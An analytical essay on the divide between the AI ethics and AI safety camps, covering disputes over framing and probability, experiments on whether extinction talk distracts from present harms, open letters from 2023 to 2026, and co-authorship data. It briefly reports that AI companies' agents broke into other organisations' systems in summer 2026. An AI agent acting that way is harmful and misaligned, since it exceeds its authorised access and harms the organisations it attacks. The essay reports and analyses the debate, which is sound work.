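The science writer Philip Ball wrote in Prospect in 2026 that the real counter-argument to the warnings "is not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing". He thinks the AI industry has set the terms of the debate by presenting its engineers as geniuses whose work nobody else can understand, and that journalists then assume the people who make the technology must know best.

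Ball quotes Bender, who objects to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". She says the media listen uncritically to people in the industry, whether they promise wonders or predict doom, but ignore critics or put them in a "sceptics box". She wants many other kinds of expertise to counter the power of technology companies.

Price and the critics disagree mainly about whose expertise counts. Price's rule is to listen to experts insofar as you can tell who they are, and he counts the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other leading AI researchers among them. But a forecast of catastrophe depends not only on computer science but also on whether a company would notice that something had gone wrong, whether a regulator would act in time, and whether the people who run banks and power grids could keep an intruder out. An AI engineer may know less about those things than a political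 scientist or a safety inspector.

But Ball's argument about framing is partly an argument about probability, because the forecast may be too high or too low if the wrong experts made it. He also disputes the substance, calling AGI "scientifically meaningless" as a description of human intelligence and saying that very few cognitive scientists share Geoffrey Hinton's suspicion that today's AI is conscious.

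The framing argument is also about what lawmakers do. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, warns in Ball's article that if we build regulations around "a future fantasy", we lose sight of where the real power lies. Ball's list of real risks includes the theft of intellectual property, the hidden labour behind AI's training data and the loss of jobs. He is especially worried about the power that society's infatuation with AI gives the industry.

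If Stilgoe accepted the 10 per cent, he would have to stop calling the danger a fantasy, but his concern about power would still make sense, because somebody owns the dangerous system and decides whether to run it. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025), in *AI going rogue?*, give a reason why work on that concern might matter even more if the danger is real. They want attention to move from the worst possible outcome to how AI is embedded in society, which they call a prerequisite for any AI future. A government that can't make a company explain an unfair benefits decision today will probably struggle to make it switch off a dangerous model in 2032.

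Ahmed describes how the safety camp passes on its framing to newcomers, a growing number of whom have no background in effective altruism or longtermism but still go through institutions that those communities have shaped. Ahmed notes that the British summit's idea of safety left out both AI errors that had deprived people of state benefits and mistranslations that had led officials to refuse asylum to refugees.

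In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) recommends laws that target specific, observable failures, with the monitoring and backup systems used in aviation. Lawmakers could then regulate AI without first agreeing on whether superintelligence is coming. She wants to keep "low‑probability catastrophes on the radar" while giving more prominence to risks that people can already measure. This ordering would be hard to defend if the probability of everyone dying were 10 per cent, which is not low for such an outcome. Rules based on observed failures may also come too late for a failure that happens only once.

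AlgorithmWatch's position paper has the fullest version of the framing argument. Loi and colleagues have three main complaints about the way longtermists and many AI companies discuss the subject:

- They treat the arrival of superintelligence as inevitable, when it is partly a choice that societies can make or refuse.
- They present guesses about an unprecedented event as if they were measured frequencies, like the results of repeated coin flips.
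- They use sums that look neutral but leave out dignity, justice and rights, which are hard to put into numbers.

The complaint about precision is partly justified, since the 10 per cent figure is a personal judgement. Price answers that risk managers often have to use rough judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. The imprecision matters more for some decisions than for others. By the earlier break-even calculation, a billion-dollar programme must remove 1/4,100 of a 10 per cent risk, or 1/41 of a 0.1 per cent risk, to match the best charities. Someone who can't tell whether the risk is 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent may still be able to support a good programme, but has much less basis for deciding on a complete halt.

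Loi and colleagues also object that no present concern can compete once longtermists count a virtually infinite number of future people. A short timeline weakens this objection considerably, because the 800 million expected deaths would outweigh most present harms even without counting future people.

The critics' remaining view is that benefits elsewhere can't simply outweigh a violation of basic rights. Suppose a government wants to read everyone's messages to AI systems, and that doing so would lower the risk of extinction from 10 to 9 per cent, saving about 80 million lives in expectation. Someone who only adds up harms would probably approve, while someone who puts rights first might refuse and look for another way. They disagree about whether governments may do certain things to people at all, even though they agree about the probability, the date and how much weight each person's life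 deserves.

Extinction would violate everyone's right to life, so people who put rights first still have reason to prevent it. Most safety research doesn't violate anyone's rights, so this disagreement affects coercive measures much more than research budgets.

### Can a sincere warning do harm?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is a normal technology, think extinction warnings are sincere but wrong, and bad for AI safety. They expect AI to matter about as much as the industrial revolution did, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant.

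These critics think AI amplifies dangers that societies already neglect. One report published before COVID-19 estimated that most countries could prepare adequately for pandemics for one or two dollars per person a year, yet governments mostly did not act. Narayanan and Kapoor object to treating AI's contribution to such a danger as a problem to solve by aligning AI, because better defences against pathogens would help no matter who or what caused the outbreak.

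They also think drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence will make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response to their work, they want governments to reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient.

The word "if" means that this argument depends on the probability. Let $q$ be the chance that AI causes the catastrophe, $L$ the loss that a drastic measure would prevent, and $c$ what the measure would cost if AI is normal. The measure is worthwhile when

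$$qL>(1-q)c$$

$c$ has to be less than $L/999$ at a risk of 0.1 per cent, but can be as high as $L/9$ at 10 per cent. Someone who moved from the lower figure to the higher should accept a value of $c$ about 110 times as large, provided the measure works. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore have to reconsider some of the interventions they now oppose. Resilience would remain a good idea, since hospitals and power grids need protection in either case, but it would not be enough against a system that could defeat every defence.

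AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that people can give certain dangers lower priority by classing them as "speculative risk". The label does confuse having no precedent with being unlikely, and a risk can be large even if nothing like it has ever happened. When evidence is poor, it makes sense to gather more, as Narayanan and Kapoor want, but there is little reason to assume that the probability is small.

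*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, written for Breakthrough Journal by two long-standing critics of environmental predictions of doom, takes a similar position. They see little evidence that AI agents act of their own volition, but add that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. They want people to trace the route to each disaster, and they expect the useful interventions to be less sweeping than either side supposes. They could accept the 10 per cent and still recommend tracing the routes, though they might be less confident that modest interventions would be enough.

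### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many of these critics also argue that extinction warnings distract from present harms. According to Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, Gebru told CNN that talk of hypothetical machines leaves discrimination, opaque decisions and concentrated power in the background. This is a claim about cause and effect, so researchers can test it.

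Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested one version of the critics' argument in three online experiments in 2024. They recruited 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants saw five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw headlines about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in content but not in style.

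The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. The same headlines mostly did not make immediate harms seem less serious, though they should have if the distraction argument were right about individuals.

| Rating of AI's immediate harms | Change in the earlier experiment | Change in June |
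|---|---|---|
| How capable AI is of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 in February | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| How likely they are within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 in May, not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |
| How large their impact would be (1 to 10) | −0.42 in May, borderline after correction | +0.11, not significant |

The correction accounts for the many hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested. Only the 0.42-point fall supports the distraction argument, and it did not recur in June. The June result deserves more trust because that experiment was larger and each person rated every statement about immediate harms, rather than only one as in May. In June, people also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had seen.

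The safety camp has emphasized this result. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* concludes that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". Hoes is more careful, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

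Her caution is sensible. Someone can start to worry about extinction without worrying any less about biased software, but a newspaper that runs a story about extinction on its front page has to put another story somewhere else. The extinction headlines in the experiments didn't displace other stories, and five headlines are also very little exposure compared with months of coverage.

Public attention to AI seems especially scarce. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Gallup polls in which only about half a per cent of Americans name AI or computers as the country's most important problem. They add that Coxon's resignation received far more coverage than the cyberattacks by groups of AI agents that summer. That suggests extinction is more newsworthy than hacking, but it doesn't show that the resignation drew coverage away from the attacks, which had received little before he resigned.

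Money and lawmakers' time are limited, as front-page space is. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants about AI policies and a petition for responsible AI, but even strong support for a policy doesn't show what a parliament will fund. Legislators also hear from companies, donors and advisers, whose priorities can differ from the public's.

The critics have some evidence of these channels of influence. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research, and that in 2022 its fellowship programme placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. Bender and Hanna's podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (2026) is about a panel on "The Existential Threat of AI" that Senator Bernie Sanders hosted. According to MDZ's *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA*,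 Gebru complains that politicians act on company press releases without consulting expert mathematicians, and that the rush produces badly drafted laws.

These examples show that the safety camp has money and access, but not what would have happened without that camp. Open Philanthropy's other main causes are in global health and wellbeing, so a dollar it withheld from AI safety would more likely buy mosquito nets than an audit of hiring software. Sanders might have spent the hours of his panel on something unrelated to AI. Extinction warnings might even have made more politicians willing to regulate AI companies, which could help the people those companies harm now. A House of Lords committee also resisted the alleged distraction. It called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not draw policymakers away from more immediate issues, though it accepted that nobody could rule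 out a catastrophe.

For someone who accepts a 10 per cent risk of extinction, "distraction" is no longer the right word, because the danger deserves attention for its own sake. But if a hearing on extinction replaces a hearing on software that wrongly cuts off people's benefits, those people lose as much as they would if the risk were zero.

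## Did the two camps move closer as expected dates drew nearer?

Forecast dates for very capable AI moved much nearer between 2023 and 2026. In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. If the AI ethics and AI safety camps differ only about probabilities and dates, as step 5 of the short-timelines argument claims, both developments should have brought them closer. Some people from each camp came to support the same demands, but they mostly kept their own reasons for doing so.

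### What would count as moving closer

The best test of step 5 would be a critic of extinction warnings who came to expect a catastrophe within years. Making its prevention her priority would support step 5, while still putting present harms first would count against it. A critic who never accepted the new forecasts is much less informative. Timnit Gebru still rejects them, so her opposition to extinction warnings is what one would expect, if step 5 is true, from someone who puts the probability near zero.

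Signatures on open letters are the easiest evidence to find, but they can mislead. In these years, some people wanted the same rule for different reasons, and others shared a fear but wanted different rules.

### The letters of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on threats from technology, published a letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that the pause would not cover all AI research or products already on sale. According to The Decoder, the signatories included Elon Musk, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Gary Marcus. Marcus was a critic of language models, so even then people could sign without being impressed by the technology.

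The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and others. Its authors replied within days in a statement published by Gebru's research institute (DAIR, 2023). They agreed with some of the recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, and that "unelected tech leaders" should not make such decisions. But they rejected the letter's reasons, calling the risks hypothetical and blaming longtermism for the neglect of harms already happening, such as the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products do, and gig workers, artists and migrants at automated borders to have a say.

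Mitchell also told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that it was unclear what "more powerful than GPT4" meant. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said.

A short timeline would weaken only some of the criticisms of the letter. The danger would be harder to dismiss as imaginary, and the objection to longtermism would be much weaker if the likely victims were already alive. But the letter would still have left out the exploited workers, and the people most affected by AI would still have had no say in it.

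Two months later, more than 350 people signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton (Goudarzi, 2023). They agreed about the danger, but the statement did not commit them to any policy. Silicon Valley did not heed the call for a pause (Semafor, *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"*, 2025). Musk, who had signed that call, later founded his own AI company.

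### A wider coalition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again with its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The preamble lists several worries, none of which requires concern for future generations: economic obsolescence, loss of freedom and dignity, threats to national security and "even potential human extinction".

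If longtermism had been the critics' main objection, this text should have been much easier for them to sign. A Future of Life Institute newsletter lists Nobel laureates, business leaders, AI company staff, artists, and political figures from Steve Bannon to Susan Rice among the signatories. It doesn't mention AI ethics researchers as a group, though some may have signed as individuals. The total was almost 65,000 when the newsletter appeared and later reached 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition. These totals reflect publicity at least as much as people changing their minds.

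A clearer sign of movement came in March 2026 with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a set of 34 principles that the institute's head, Max Tegmark, helped coordinate. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* names Bengio and Russell among the individual endorsers, along with Meredith Whittaker, who had called existential risk a ghost story. The declaration's page lists an equally mixed group of organisations, including the safety groups ControlAI and Pause AI, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the consumer group Public Citizen and the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

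Whittaker could endorse these principles without changing her mind about extinction. Two of their five themes are the concentration of power and corporate accountability, which she and other critics had been writing about for years. The measures include compulsory labels on AI-generated content, which both camps already supported in 2023, and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm. "Stochastic Parrots" had demanded that builders answer for their products, though not in that form. On this evidence, the safety camp moved towards the critics at least as much as Whittaker moved towards it.

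Shorter forecasts don't explain the timing very well either. Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears* relays a report by The Verge that the declaration grew out of a meeting of about 90 people in New Orleans in early January 2026. That month, the press reported that the AI Futures Project, which publishes one of the best-known forecasts, had moved its dates later, and the project did not move them earlier again until April. Forecasts in general were still much shorter than in 2023, so they may have played some part. But the organisers also made a choice unrelated to dates when they kept the AI industry out of the meeting, unlike at an earlier conference in 2017, and invited civil society groups that say AI is already disrupting their members' lives.

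### What AI company staff signed

The next big letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), was published in late July. In it, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signers included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described the request as preparation for a slowdown "if it ever becomes necessary".

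Only employees of these companies could sign, so the absence of outside critics doesn't mean they refused. The signatures also show little about why people signed. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised the letter for not spelling out the existential threats, which let people sign without accepting a particular view of the risks. Some signatories added comments, and these varied too. Shengjia Zhao expected "unprecedented social and safety risks", while Laura Weidinger objected to a race without assurances about governance, safety or "the technology serving the public interest".

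The letter appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed the most serious of the summer's incidents. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the incident shook even Altman, a leading supporter of fast development, who said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". His change of tone followed a present harm, a security breach, while the signatories based their request on a forecast that AI companies could be close to automating AI research. Because the breach and the forecast came in the same month, nobody can say how many signatures each prompted.

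| Text | What the signatories wanted | Reasons in the text | Some of the signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A six-month pause in training the most powerful models | Powerful "digital minds", economic and political disruption | Musk, Bengio, Russell, Marcus |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Global priority for reducing the risk of extinction | Extinction | Altman, Hassabis, Hinton |
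| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A ban until there is scientific consensus and public support | Obsolescence, lost freedoms, national security, extinction | Hinton, Bengio, Bannon, Rice |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | 34 principles, with labels and criminal liability | Human control, concentrated power, corporate accountability | Bengio, Russell, Whittaker, Bannon |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | Tools for slowing automated AI research | AI that improves faster than people can understand or control it | Pachocki, Kaplan |

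The May 2023 statement united people who shared a fear, without specifying what to do about it. The March 2026 declaration was nearly the opposite, since it united people behind specific rules even if they feared different things. Whittaker joined the declaration but not the statement.

The July letter did not win over critics who put power and justice first. Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* argues that government-backed pacing could make a few companies indispensable for defining the dangers and writing the rules. It also objects that the letter omits who will own AI, how armies and police will use it, and "whose lives and futures will be valued". The list closely resembles the one in the 2023 reply to the pause letter, despite three years of shorter forecasts. Unlike that reply, this argument doesn't depend on calling the danger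 imaginary, because a government could give a few companies too much power whether or not they were right about the risk.

AI company staff have also campaigned on a present issue. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging limits on military AI after Anthropic rejected an arrangement with the American Department of War that their own employers were reportedly negotiating to accept. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes their complaint that officials were trying to "divide each company with fear that the other will give in". Officials were already applying this pressure, so the complaint did not depend on when superintelligence might arrive.

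### Do the two research fields work together?

Co-authorship is a useful second measure because people who sign letters are not typical of the researchers in either field. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 114 terms from safety research and 102 from ethics research and had a language model check the matches, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They counted a paper as mixed if it had terms from both lists, and as pure safety or pure ethics otherwise. Only 609 papers, or 9.5 per cent, were mixed.

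Roytburg and Miller then built a network of authors who had written papers together, leaving out anyone with just one paper. This removed more than three-quarters of the authors and left 4,564. In this network, 83.1 per cent of the links joined two authors in the same category. Roytburg and Miller take this as proof of a schism, and it fits Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's finding that the two literatures rarely engage with each other.

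The overall share of 83.1 per cent is higher than the separate shares that Roytburg and Miller report for safety authors (73.5 per cent) and ethics authors (68.2 per cent). That is possible only if the overall share is calculated on a different basis, probably because of how it treats authors with mixed records, who make up 51 per cent of the network. If half of the regular authors have used terms from both fields, the two fields are less separate than 83.1 per cent suggests, although using the other field's terms is very different from sharing its priorities.

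Roytburg and Miller claim that contact between the fields depends on a very small group of researchers, but most of this dependence comes from how AI researchers collaborate in general rather than from the divide between safety and ethics. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, and this share falls to zero if the 100 best-connected authors are removed. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 1 per cent still lay on 52.9 per cent of the chains, and the share fell to zero in the same way.

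Another of their tests better shows the size of the gap. Five or fewer co-authorship links connect 16.9 per cent of safety-ethics pairs, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels are random, so the separation is real but not enormous.

The study's main limitation here is that it gives one figure for the whole period, which can't show whether the camps moved closer. Researchers could calculate the same share for each year to see whether it fell as forecasts shortened. The yearly figures would still miss the events of 2026, and they would lag behind any change because papers take months to write and publish.

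Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers between the fields are more social and institutional than intellectual, because the fields share many topics but have separate conferences, funders and university departments. For example, ethics researchers who want transparency and safety researchers who study interpretability are both trying to understand opaque models. They measured who writes with whom, not why, so their explanation is a guess, though a sensible one. If it is right, two researchers could agree on every probability, date and moral weight and still never work together, so continued separation would be no evidence against step 5. Based on their explanation, Roytburg and Miller propose joint conference tracks that require technical and social scientists to write together, and shared tests in which a model must both resist misuse and treat groups fairly.

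### September 2026

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, he accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", as McQue reports. His former colleague Evan Hubinger supported the warning. He puts the risk of extinction within ten years at more than 10 per cent, according to The Standard's *Guardrails for the machine age*. When the BBC asked Hinton about such an estimate, he seemed to think it was not unreasonable, the Indian newspaper Financial Express reports.

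These warnings were about people alive today, as Scott Alexander had recommended in 2022. Much of the public opposition to them was about probability. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said there was "zero chance AI will end the world by 2030". His date is earlier than Hubinger's, which hides part of the disagreement. If Hubinger's 10 per cent were spread evenly over ten years, about 3 per cent would fall before the start of 2030, which is still far from zero.

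Mark Zuckerberg objected for a different reason. In August he had argued that concern about AI was overstated and that the bigger danger was a single company or government controlling it. The ethics camp has long warned about concentrated power too, but it usually draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that companies like his should be regulated.

Steve Bannon, a former strategist for Donald Trump, and Bernie Sanders, a socialist senator, formed an unusual alliance that month. At the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, both called for government oversight, corporate accountability and restrictions on AI development, but they agreed less on the details. McQue reports that Sanders wanted an immediate pause, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a treaty with China. Bannon wanted slower development, a national regulator and an end to all Chinese access to American AI technology, which would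 be hard to pursue alongside a treaty.

McQue writes that Bannon and others on the populist right worry about jobs, the political power of technology companies, child safety and threats to religious values. None of these worries depends on extinction, and most are closer to the ethics camp's list than to Hubinger's. Yet neither Bannon nor Sanders comes from the ethics camp. The alliance shows that fear of AI had spread across party lines, but McQue's guide, published later, still lists AI ethics and AI safety as separate factions with different priorities.

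Gebru did not move towards the safety camp. Fakti reports that by the time of her CNN interview towards the end of the year, she had received the 2026 Right Livelihood Award for criticising concentrated power in the AI industry.

### Courts and elections in the autumn

In October, governments responded separately to AI dangers that might grow and to harm that AI has allegedly already caused. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that the Trump administration's new Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting and commissioned a study of AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. The same week's news included a consumer-protection lawsuit by eight state attorneys general, who claim that ChatGPT harms minors. Neither effort obviously displaced the other, though a single week can't show what either would have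 achieved alone.

The safety camp gained new partners in the November congressional elections. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, counts $44.4 million of spending by groups that a campaign-finance tracker classes as "pro-safety", against $27.9 million by groups opposed to regulation. The "pro-safety" label covers two different movements. One is a network that fears catastrophe from advanced AI, received $40 million from Anthropic and supported candidates in both parties. The other consists of what Gage calls AI populists, who think the problem is who controls AI, not the technology itself. One populist group said its goal was "to make AI money politically toxic", which makes an alliance with the Anthropic-funded network awkward.

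According to Gage, the ethics camp has influence but spent nothing on the elections. We therefore can't tell from its absence from the results whether its members had changed their minds. The results are also hard to interpret because, although all ten candidates whom the populist groups targeted lost, most were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 seats in the House of Representatives.

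### Other reasons for the new alliances

A common opponent may explain more of the cooperation than a common forecast. Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million from technology investors, set out in 2025 to discourage politicians from regulating AI. That gave people who wanted regulation a reason to work together, whether they feared extinction, biased software or a data centre next door. Such alliances can form quickly and break up once the opponent is weaker or it is time to write the law.

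The companies' conduct is another possible cause. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that extinction warnings were not new in September. They think two things made the difference. Safety advocates were frustrated that the public had taken little notice of the summer's agent incidents, so they were ready to amplify Coxon's warning. The public also learned that many executives believe a catastrophe is fairly likely and are racing to build superintelligence anyway. That looks reckless even to people who think the executives are wrong about the danger, so it could lead more people to support regulation without changing anyone's estimate of the risk.

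Media attention makes the change look larger than it was. The agent incidents caused no known harm to ordinary people, and hacks are in the news every day, so Narayanan and Kapoor aren't surprised that few people noticed them. A resignation over fears about the end of the world makes a better news story, but a month of headlines about extinction doesn't show that researchers in either camp had changed their views.

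It also doesn't show that the public had made AI a priority. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish *concern*, which people express when pollsters ask about AI, from *salience*, which is how high they rank it among all issues. Concern is high but salience is very low, so only half a per cent of people put AI first in Gallup's polls. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most of those people are thinking of something fairly ordinary, such as a data centre in their community.

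An NBC exit poll that Gage cites seems to contradict this, since 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the two polls used different questions, and someone can call AI a major factor when a pollster suggests it and still name the cost of living as the country's biggest problem. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, which were on the ballot in many places. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local measures on data centres, but they could do so because of electricity bills or noise, without any opinion about what AI might do by 2030.
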